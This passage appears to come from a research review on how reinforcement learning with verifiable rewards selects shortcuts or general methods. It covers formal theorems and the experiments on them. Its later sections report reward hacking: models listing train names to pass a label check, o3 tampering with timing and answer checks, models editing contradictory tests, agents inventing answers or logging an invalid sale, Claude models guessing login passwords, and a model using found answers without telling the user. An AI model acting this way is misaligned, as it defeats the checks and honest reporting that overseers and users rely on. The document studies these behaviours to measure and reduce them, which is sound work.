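$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, *P*\* is the set of policies with the highest possible reward, Π is the set that the network can represent, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the network can represent any mix of answers, the policy in *P*\* closest to the base model is the base model with its rejected answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up by the same factor. The odds between a passing shortcut and a passing method therefore stay as they were in the base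 model, as in Liu's idealized training, even if the shortcut is easier to learn.

### The screening theorem

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether training finds a shortcut or a general method depends on which is easier to learn. It treats a prompt as a combination of two features and noise. The causal feature *C* is the structure from which the answer follows, and the shortcut feature *S* is a pattern that goes with the right answer only in the training data. In the experiment where each problem's answer was also its question number, *S* would be the question number and *C* the mathematics.

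Their theorem needs two assumptions. One is that, on the training problems, the reward *R* is independent of the causal feature given the shortcut feature:

$$R \perp C \mid S$$

Someone who knows the question number can already predict which answer will pass, so the mathematics adds no information. In causal-model terms, the question number (*S*) screens off the mathematics (*C*). This no longer holds on problems from other sources, where the question number doesn't predict the answer.

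The other assumption is that the shortcut is much easier to learn:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}(S;\epsilon) \ll \mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}(C;\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}$, the optimization complexity, is the smallest number of samples that would teach a network the feature to within error ε, starting from random parameters and using the best schedule of learning rates.

The theorem concludes that training on outcomes admits an internal representation $Z^* \approx h(S)$, built from the shortcut alone, which is enough to earn the reward and which satisfies

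$$I(Z^*; C \mid S) = 0$$

This conditional mutual information measures how much information the representation adds about *C* when *S* is already known. If the screening is only approximate, the information is small instead of zero.

### How much the assumptions already contain

The proof assumes most of its conclusion. Independence means that a representation built from *S* alone can earn full reward. The mutual information equation then holds for this representation without any training, since a function of *S* can't contain any information about *C* beyond what *S* contains. To support the remaining claim, that training favours this representation, Chen and colleagues compare the two levels of difficulty and state that training finds the easier solution. They do not derive this from GRPO or any other update rule. They cite work on simplicity bias in ordinary supervised training and analyse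 an objective that trades reward against compression, which they describe as a conceptual stand-in for the real one.

The independence assumption alone doesn't favour the shortcut either. If the mathematics determines the right answer as fully as the question number does, the reward is also independent of *S* given *C*. Swapping the letters would then give a theorem in which the method screens off the shortcut. Only difficulty distinguishes the two. Chen and colleagues measure difficulty from random parameters, whereas RLVR starts from a base model. If that model can already use the method and has never used the cue, the inequality could be reversed.

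The theorem is more useful for identifying when shortcuts are a risk. A developer can't easily measure optimization complexity but can check how well a suspected cue predicts the answers in a training set. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents to decide when to call a tool and varied how closely a superficial cue in the prompt correlated with the need for the tool. The agents relied on the cue more as the correlation rose, and the effect largely disappeared below about 80%. A cue that is right 90% of the time falls far short of screening off the task, so shortcuts form under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) may explain why, since it derives conditions under which training favors a simpler policy over one that earns more reward.

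Besides being influenced by correlation, the agents took up a cue more readily when its meaning fitted the tool, which suggests that associations already in the base model matter. They may also have taken up cues more readily as they became better at using the tool.

### The coverage bound

A second result from Chen and colleagues applies to a model that already relies on the shortcut. Group all possible problems by the reasoning they require, and let the coverage η be the share of the groups in which the training shortcut still works. Let δ be the least average loss the model can have on the rest. Then its risk on problems from outside the training distribution satisfies

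$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{ood}} \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

The proof splits the risk into η times the loss where the shortcut works and 1 − η times the loss where it fails, then drops the part that can't be negative.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the shortcut does no better than a coin flip where it fails, so δ, measured as an error rate, is 0.5. The model then gets at least 10% of problems wrong with 80% coverage, and at least 2.5% wrong with 95% coverage. If the shortcut is always wrong where it fails, these minimum error rates double. The bound doesn't depend on the number of training problems, so it is the same for ten million problems from one source as for ten thousand.

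The floor holds only while the model keeps using the shortcut, and more data can change that, though Chen and colleagues take the floor as a reason why more data may not fix bad reasoning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) models supervised learning as compression. The learner minimizes the length of its rule plus an added length for every example that the rule gets wrong, so it moves to a more complex rule when the savings on examples exceed the rule's extra length.

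Suppose a 100-bit shortcut is right on 95% of yes-or-no training problems and a 1,000-bit method is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per problem, so after roughly 3,100 problems the method becomes the shorter description of the answers. The threshold is probably higher for RLVR, since a verdict usually carries less information than a label. If the shortcut is right on every training problem, it needs no corrections and stays shorter. More data from the same source can therefore favor the method only if the shortcut sometimes fails. Problems on which it fails matter out of proportion to their number, because only they give the method an advantage.

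### Arithmetic with altered rules

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, kept the 472 that passed a quality check, and had a language model rewrite each one under a false rule. A prompt might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the false rule. In the theory's terms, reciting ordinary mathematics is the shortcut, and applying the rule in the prompt is the causal feature.

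| Model | Reward | Standard problems | Altered problems | Altered as share of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 77% |

Models trained on outcomes often restated the false rule correctly, then reverted to the usual order of operations a few lines later. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using problems where, for example, a plus sign meant multiplication. In the outcome-trained model, the classifiers identified the printed symbol almost perfectly but did only about as well as chance on the intended operation. In the process-trained model, they could identify the intended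 operation from the deeper layers.

The gap between the two kinds of reward is large and appears in all three models. But Chen and colleagues report no scores from before the reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't show that outcome rewards *caused* the failure. After pretraining on ordinary arithmetic, the models may well have already done badly with false rules, in which case outcome training merely failed to help. The "shortcut" is also an odd one, because the usual order of operations is a sound method for ordinary problems and a stated rule of arithmetic is relevant information. The test therefore measures whether a model can override its usual method when instructed to.

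Chen and colleagues also note that the gap was 29.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 35.6 for the larger one, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorizing shortcuts. The last column of the table gives little support to this, since both models kept about 55% of their standard accuracy on the altered problems. The larger model also scored higher than the smaller one on both the standard and the altered problems.

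### A task where training finds the method

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The task has two separate chains of *n* points each. The prompt lists the links of both chains and then names a starting point, and the model must give the end of the chain containing that point. If the chains are 4→7→2→5 and 1→8→3→6 and the start is 7, the answer is 5. The reward depends only on which end the model gives, so a guess between the two ends is right half the time.

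A transformer of fixed depth probably cannot solve every version of this task in one step. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that if it could, it could also work out the combined effect of a long list of shuffles of five objects. Complexity theorists widely believe that circuits of fixed depth, which is roughly what such a transformer is before it writes anything, cannot do that (the conjecture is TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). If they are right, the model has to write intermediate points to solve every version, though a one-step guess could still often be right.

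Even with intermediate steps, the reward doesn't determine which procedure the model uses. The model can walk forward along the chain to the end, or it can step backward most of the time and forward occasionally, while almost never changing chains. The second procedure can take arbitrarily many steps, but it eventually reaches the right end, so it can also earn nearly full reward.

The wandering walk is inefficient, but it would still give correct answers on new and longer chains, so it counts as a general method by the definition used here. The task also has no shortcut feature in the sense of Chen and colleagues, because the labels and the choice of chain are random and only the links in the prompt predict the answer. The theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore concerns which of several correct procedures training selects. It does not contradict the screening theorem, whose main assumption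 fails in this task.

### Why easy problems matter

Whether training succeeds depends on how many of the training problems are easy. If $\mathcal{Q}(i)$ is the probability that a problem starts at the *i*-th point of its chain, the *s*-simplicity mass is

$$\sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1} \mathcal{Q}(i)$$

the probability that the start lies within *s* steps of the end. With chains of 20 points and every start equally likely, for example, the 3-simplicity mass is 3/19, or about 16%.

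Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if this mass is some *c* > 0 for a fixed distance *s*, then after training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

each step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, on any test distribution, including starts much further from the end. Halving the share of easy problems doubles this bound. The proof also requires that no training problems be of middling difficulty, but the researchers think this is a quirk of the proof, and their experiments succeed without it.

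If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model learns almost nothing for a time exponential in $n$. At all times below $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where κ is a positive constant, its output distribution stays within ε of the initial one in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event).

The reason is that an untrained model wanders. Ran-Milo and colleagues call a move a long jump if it changes the distance to the end by two or more, and they show that after a long jump the walk is equally likely to finish at either end. If *h*(*v*) is the probability of at least one long jump from start *v*, and $\bar S(v)$ is the success rate of walks without one, the overall success rate is

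$$S(v) = (1-h(v))\,\bar S(v) + \tfrac12\,h(v)$$

Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of a long jump. A walk from three steps away avoids long jumps at most 73% of the time, and a walk from fifty steps away at most about 0.5% of the time. From far away, the success rate is therefore almost exactly one half whatever the model does, and small changes to its parameters have no visible effect on reward. From nearby, stepping forward clearly increases reward, and the parameters that control a step near the end also control the steps further back.

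Training favours the efficient procedure because, while the model still makes mistakes, a shorter walk gives it fewer chances to make one and so passes more often. The same pressure would presumably favour a quick guess in a task where such guesses usually pass.

The outcome also depends on the base model, which the proof assumes already steps forward somewhat more often than backward. Reinforcement learning then amplifies this preference. The proof covers only a one-layer network with linear attention, trained with exact gradients.

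### From chains to equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues ran experiments on the same task without most of these simplifications. When the network was trained on chains of 12 points with starts at every distance from the end, it solved 99.3% of test problems and went straight to the end in 94.2%. When it was trained only on starts within four steps of the end, it solved every test problem by going straight to the end, including those that needed eleven steps.

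They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a similar but wordier task. Each prompt had 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one. Equations in shuffled order defined most of the variables in terms of others. A problem's difficulty was the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the requested variable, and the test used only problems of difficulty 14.

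| Lengths in training | Qwen on length 14 | Llama on length 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so training on the target problems alone taught the models almost nothing. Training on problems that were all shorter than the test problems worked almost as well as the full mix. The number of difficulty levels does not explain the difference, because when every training set had three levels, Qwen scored 96.8% with the levels spread out and 52.9% with all three hard. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that training only on very simple problems did not carry over to hard ones, whereas it did in the chain experiment.

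A smaller experiment used a 100-million-parameter model whose pretraining included worked solutions to easier problems. After training on a mixture of problems, the model solved 85% of the hardest ones at least once in 128 tries, compared with 43% after training on only the hardest.

A rough calculation shows how these results relate to shortcuts. Suppose the model follows the right procedure along a single chain of equations, but gets each step wrong one time in ten, which flips the value it passes on. Its answer is right 82% of the time after two steps and 52% of the time after 14, since an even number of flips cancels out. The verifier therefore rewards this error-prone version of the method barely more often than random guessing on the hard problems, but much more often on the easy ones.

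*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) extends the theory to problems of varying difficulty. Beyond a critical length, the gradient again becomes exponentially flat. Progress is smooth if the lengths are closely spaced, because the easier problems keep providing signal while the next ones become learnable. With large gaps between lengths, training goes through long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

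### The base-model barrier

Easy problems help only if the model sometimes solves them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how the cost of training depends on the base model's chance of success. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response of *N* tokens, each chosen from *k* options, and training adjusts only the last layer of the model. For prompts where the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient reaches an error rate of ε with a number of reward queries (checks of an answer) of about

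$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha + \frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how clearly the best possible parameters separate right tokens from wrong ones. If the base model is right once in a thousand tries, this is affordable. If it does no better than picking tokens at random, α is $k^{-N}$, and for 128 tokens with 32 options each, 1/α is more than 10¹⁹².

For the error over all prompts, what matters is a property they call the likelihood quantile:

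$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : \mathbb{P}_x(q(y^*(x)\mid x) \le \alpha) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $q(y^*(x)\mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving the correct response to prompt *x*. Suppose a base model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on 95% of prompts and is no better than random on the rest. Getting the error below 10% takes relatively few queries because training can ignore the remaining 5% of prompts. Getting it below 1% requires solving some of them, which takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other algorithm limited to outcome rewards can avoid this. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) earlier proved a similar lower bound using a different measure of the base model's coverage.

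In a simulation, the base model gave the right response with probability below 10⁻¹² in four of 32 clusters of prompts. Outcome rewards left those four clusters at zero, but rewards for each correct token raised their average. Similarly, a four-digit lock can take 10,000 tries to open, but at most 40 if each correct digit clicks into place.

In RLVR for mathematics, unlike in this setting, the verifier accepts any text with the right final answer. A lucky guess can therefore be accepted, so the exponential barrier need not apply to getting an answer accepted, though a rare derivation is still just as hard to find.

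### A denser reward

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested in small, controlled experiments whether a better reward can compensate for a weak base model. One task was to produce a particular film quotation. The sparse reward required the exact words, while the dense reward gave partial credit based on how few single-character edits would turn the model's text into the quotation. The other task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition: count the pairs of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) from −100 to 100 for which 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0, of which there are 117.

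| Model and task | Success before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, cause the failure to learn rare behaviour. The second and last rows support this conclusion. But the dense reward did not help Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, or versions of the other models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the target. There is also no fixed starting rate above which sparse rewards work. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and learned the quotation perfectly from the sparse reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct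 started at 3.9% on the AIME problem and barely improved.

Writing a dense reward like the one for the AIME problem requires having already solved the problem. A second language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as finding the correct relations between *x* and *y*, and gave more credit for later ones. An answer of 118 earned 0.6 because it results from counting the pair (0, 0) twice. The reward also penalized solutions that repeated steps without making progress or left the final answer unmarked.

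The researchers trained and tested the model on this one problem, so its 92.2% success rate is not evidence that it learned a method that works on other problems. But they found that it combined partial steps into valid solutions different from the one used in fine-tuning. One weakness of the reward was that a near miss earned partial credit. The model they had trained to avoid 117 never gave the right answer again, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the credit for answering 118, so it may have settled on that answer.

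### Where the results agree and where they conflict

Ran-Milo and colleagues, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, and Clay and colleagues all find that the base model must produce the method, or at least pieces that earn reward, often enough for training to reinforce them. According to the theories of selection, the method must also pass more often than the alternatives on the training problems. Easy problems help by giving the method fewer chances to make a mistake, and problems where the shortcut's cue no longer predicts the answer help by making the shortcut fail. In both cases the choice of problems can matter more than their number.

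These two remedies can work against each other, because rough heuristics often do best on easy problems. On a set of easy remainder problems with exponents 4, 8 and 12, guessing "1" would earn the reward every time. The chain task contains no such cues, so the theorems about it may not hold for training sets that do. A developer who adds easy problems would also need to vary the exponents.

The rules about ease of learning and closeness to the base model still conflict. Suppose a base model uses a sound method nine times in ten, and the training set contains a perfect cue that the model has so far ignored. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will shift towards the cue, while the theorem in *RL's Razor* predicts that it will mostly keep its method. The experiment with altered arithmetic doesn't show which prediction is right, because the ordinary rules were both the easiest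 for the models to apply and the most familiar. The tool-use experiment partly supports both predictions. Agents picked up cues in training, but more readily when the cue already fitted the tool.

The results also differ on whether outcome rewards are enough. In the equation task, training with them took models from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on the hardest problems. In the worst case that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse, such training would need exponentially many queries. The results probably differ because the equation problems have more in common. Each one repeats the same step, so progress on short chains carries over to long ones, whereas a worst-case proof can include problems that progress on other problems doesn't help solve. Competition mathematics falls somewhere in between, since some techniques recur across many problems and others are needed only once.

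## Answers that pass the verifier without doing the task

The chain and equation problems each had a single right answer, so the verifier only had to compare the model's answer with it. Many other tasks, such as writing a program or a rule, have countless correct answers. For these, the verifier can only test for something that every good answer should have, such as passing certain tests or giving the right labels, and some bad answers have it too. The train task of Helff and colleagues gives the cleanest evidence of what happens when training rewards such answers, because it includes an exact test for them and an experiment that changed only the verifier.

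### A rule and a list of labels

Their benchmark, SLR-Bench, has 1,000 tasks in four difficulty tiers, subdivided into 20 levels. For each task, the model receives facts about some trains and their cars, along with each train's direction. It must write a minimal logical rule that picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one. Its instructions are to find the underlying pattern in the trains' attributes.

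In the two-train example, train0 has a red car called car0 and goes east, while train1 has a blue car called car1 and goes west. The intended answer is a rule with variables, under which any train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. The shortcut just lists each train by name with its direction, train0 east and train1 west. The verifier runs each answer on the facts and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones, and both answers pass.

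Researchers usually judge a rule by the labels it produces, a method called extensional verification. Comparing the rule word for word with a known solution would be worse, because a correct rule can list its conditions in any order and use any letters for its variables.

The renaming test described earlier, which Helff and colleagues call isomorphic perturbation testing, adds a second run. Train0 with its red car0 becomes t1 with a red car c1, and train1 with its blue car1 becomes t2 with a blue car c2. The model's original answer must then label the renamed trains.

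| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| a train with a red car goes east | passes | passes |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | passes | fails |
| a train that has car0 goes east | passes | fails |

The third answer fails because it refers to a car that no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first run and fails the second. The model writes only one answer, so the test avoids the noise of sampling again from a changed prompt. It also works on closed models, whose chain of thought outsiders can't read.

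The third row is a small version of a rule GPT-5 wrote for one of the larger tasks, under which a train goes east if it has any one of a list of named cars. Helff and colleagues find this form especially worrying, and suggest that training may push models to hide what they are doing. But the model may have written the list this way simply because the task asks for a rule. We can't tell from the output alone which explanation is right.

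Renaming detects only answers that depend on names. Suppose a model described each eastbound train in full (such as "one red car and two short ones" or "three blue cars") and joined the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, the answer would pass the renaming test, even though it lists the trains one by one like the other answers. Failing the test is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, but passing it doesn't prove that the model found the pattern. Detecting a list of descriptions would require new trains with new combinations of attributes.

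### Which models produced lists

Helff and colleagues tested 14 models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, and took one answer per task. A correct rule here is one that passes both runs.

| Model | Correct rules, hardest tier | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
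| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| eight models classed as non-RLVR | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

In their text, the totals are 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20, and GPT-5-mini's counts are 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high effort. (The tier-by-tier counts behind the table add up to 41, 459 and 83.)

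Nearly three quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models. On the hardest tier, it found a correct rule for 3% of the tasks and gave a shortcut for another 74%. A verifier that checked only labels would have scored it at about 77% there and GPT-5 at about 50%, reversing their ranking. The trend with difficulty holds even without GPT-5-nano, with 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half.

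Helff and colleagues take the counts for GPT-5-mini as a sign that models may spend extra computation looking for ways around the verifier. Perhaps some of it is spent that way, but at high effort the model produced about 250 more correct rules across the benchmark than at low effort, and 83 more shortcuts, so roughly three in four of the additional passes came from correct rules.

The eight models classed as non-RLVR are GPT-4-era models, the chat version of GPT-5, and the Ministral family, which reasons before answering. They produced no shortcuts in 8,000 answers, although several failed almost every task in the hardest tier. Evidently, a model that can't find the rule doesn't necessarily write a list instead.

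It is harder to tell from this table whether RLVR makes the difference. Olmo-3 32B and Olmo-3 7B were both trained with RLVR and also gave no shortcuts. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of its models had RLVR. The model families also differ in size, data and much else. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, so fewer of them could pass the verifier, with or without a shortcut. The closest comparison is between Olmo-3 32B and Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same training setup but a longer period of RLVR. Shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000 tasks. The count is small, and the longer training changed more than the number of shortcuts, since accuracy on the easiest tier fell from 99% to 81%.

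### Changing only the verifier

The controlled experiment avoids these problems. Helff and colleagues took two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model that had not yet been through RLVR and trained both on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, using the standard Olmo-3 procedure. One copy's reward came from the verifier that checks labels under the original names, and the other's came from the verifier that checks them after renaming. They tracked both verifiers' scores in both runs, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

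In the first run, the two scores rose together for about 250 steps. Then the score under the original names kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. If every accepted answer earns the full 10 points, roughly 35% of the model's answers were passing only because of the names. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

The algorithm, the tasks and the starting model were the same in both runs, so the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts. RLVR produced lists only when the verifier rewarded them, which also helps explain why the released Olmo-3 7B was trained with RLVR but didn't learn to write them. The first 250 steps are consistent with the model rarely writing lists at the start, since training can't reinforce an answer until the model samples it.

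The experiment covers one model size and one kind of task, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for mathematics or other forms of reasoning. They also knew the shortcut in advance, so they could build a verifier that excluded it, which a developer can't do for an unfamiliar loophole.

### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a wider comparison in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which an unintended action scores well, five of them outside programming. In one, an agent has to complete several tasks and save its answers, but the file describing one task is empty. The agent learns from the prompt that a loose check will look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. An agent that invents an answer without mentioning the empty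 file has gamed the specification. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

The researchers tested four pairs of open models in these settings, comparing each model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest rise was in an Olmo-3 model whose "before" version had already learned from the written reasoning of two RLVR-trained models, so it may have started with some of their habits. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. If models carry over habits from training, the rate should rise more in coding, because RLVR training data consists largely of mathematics and code.

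Comparing a model with its own predecessor removes most of the differences between families that complicate the train results, but some of the later models were also trained on preference data or with learned reward models. The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat, so part of the rise in gaming may reflect skill more than inclination. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the gaming repeats exploits that earned reward in training and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that such training encourages.

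Their results on reasoning effort are weaker than those for GPT-5-mini. All six models they tested gamed more at high effort than at low overall, but for three the difference was within the margin of error, and each model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models as agents on multi-step tasks with tools. Their rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. Closing off the exploits cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing success on the tasks. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently depends a good deal on the other training a model receives and on how many loopholes the environment offers.

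### Coding agents that can see the tests

A model has more ways to pass the verifier without doing the task in programming than in the train task, because an agent can often read the tests and sometimes change them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 and other models of the time and described what it saw in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. In other tasks, it altered the comparison with the correct answer so that any answer would pass.

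How often this happened varied widely with the task. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR points out that on RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to find a way around it and may also have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software. METR reviewed runs that had suspiciously high scores or that another model had flagged. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

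Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided that kind of investigation in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that cannot be passed honestly. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. In the "one-off" version a single expected value is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version the tests require both the correct value and the wrong one. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so the right response was to fail and point out the problem, and every pass was a cheat.

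On the one-off versions, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software repositories, but only 2.9% of those that asked for a single function. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that counted calls so that the same input could produce two different outputs.

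Small changes in the setup had large effects, shown here for the conflicting versions:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stricter instructions | single functions | 92% → 1% | above 85% → 33% | – |
| stricter instructions | repositories | 66% → 54% | – | 55% → 50% |
| an option to stop and call for a human | repositories | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

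Cheating fell under the strictest instructions, which told the model to stop if a test was inconsistent with the description and not to shape its code around it. Letting models resubmit after feedback on a failed attempt raised their average cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models also produced fewer honest solutions because they lost a legitimate source of information.

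### Why difficulty can work both ways

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version, which was the opposite of what they had expected. But Helff and colleagues found far more shortcuts on hard tasks, and in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks exploited harder variants more often.

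The conflict disappears once we consider how difficulty affects the shortcut. Listing the eastbound trains takes about the same work at every level of SLR-Bench, while finding the rule gets much harder, so the advantage of writing the list grows. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a large code repository, even cheating requires some understanding of the code. No honest solution to an impossible task can pass, so difficulty can affect only the cheat's chance of passing. Harder problems favour shortcuts when they lower the intended method's chance of passing but not the shortcut's. The same comparison of acceptance rates governs the GRPO update, but here it is made across tasks.

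The same comparison may explain why the use of shortcuts doesn't vary consistently with model size. GPT-5 could find many of the rules that GPT-5-nano couldn't, and gave far fewer shortcuts. On the impossible repository tasks, greater programming skill could only help a model cheat, and Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. The exception was the Claude family, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

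### Models released in 2026

Later models cheat less on comparable tests, but cheating is still not rare. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when prompted not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

Developers can also check their own training for cheating that earns reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes using another model to search training episodes for cheating, meaning attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large family of coding environments, cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models, and the rate stayed roughly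 stable during training. Attempts were far more common. The search flagged between 20% and 28% of episodes on the environments that the recent models shared, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The two measures cover different sets of environments, but the gap between them suggests that the rate of rewarded cheating is low in large part because cheating fails in many environments.

Outcomes were worse where the environments were weaker. Some of Anthropic's training tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen opened on a login page without providing a password. The model could earn reward only by getting past the page, so training favoured guessing common passwords. Anthropic then built test tasks with a login page but none of the flawed training setups. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps in about 20%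 of runs. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training until it could improve them.

The company had tested these environments for loopholes, but with older models that couldn't find some of them. A verifier that is good enough for one generation of models can therefore fail with the next.

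Anthropic also gave models coding tasks where the solution was somewhere in the files, for example in an earlier version of the code. Mythos 5.1 used such an answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Using the files may be sensible, but a user who isn't told will take the result as evidence that the model worked out the solution itself.

OpenAI reports a related test for GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

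Developers have reasons to care about reward hacking besides inflated scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write that rewarding some hacks can make a model behave worse in other ways, including by sabotaging oversight. They cite a 2025 study of reward hacking in Anthropic's production training by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues.

### Bad reasoning or an incomplete specification?

It would be odd to call most of these answers failures to reason, because a model needs some reasoning to see that a list of names will satisfy a label check, and a good deal to defeat a contradictory test suite. But the answers don't depend on the skill that the task was meant to exercise. If a model only lists the eastbound trains, we can't tell whether it could have found the rule.

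Some of these answers are also fair readings of the instructions. Under the loosest ImpossibleBench prompt, the model had to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, and it had no instructions about which took priority. With strict instructions, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the single-function tasks. METR raises the similar possibility that models treat some tasks as a game in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had followed the user's intention, on some tasks o3 reliably answered that it had.

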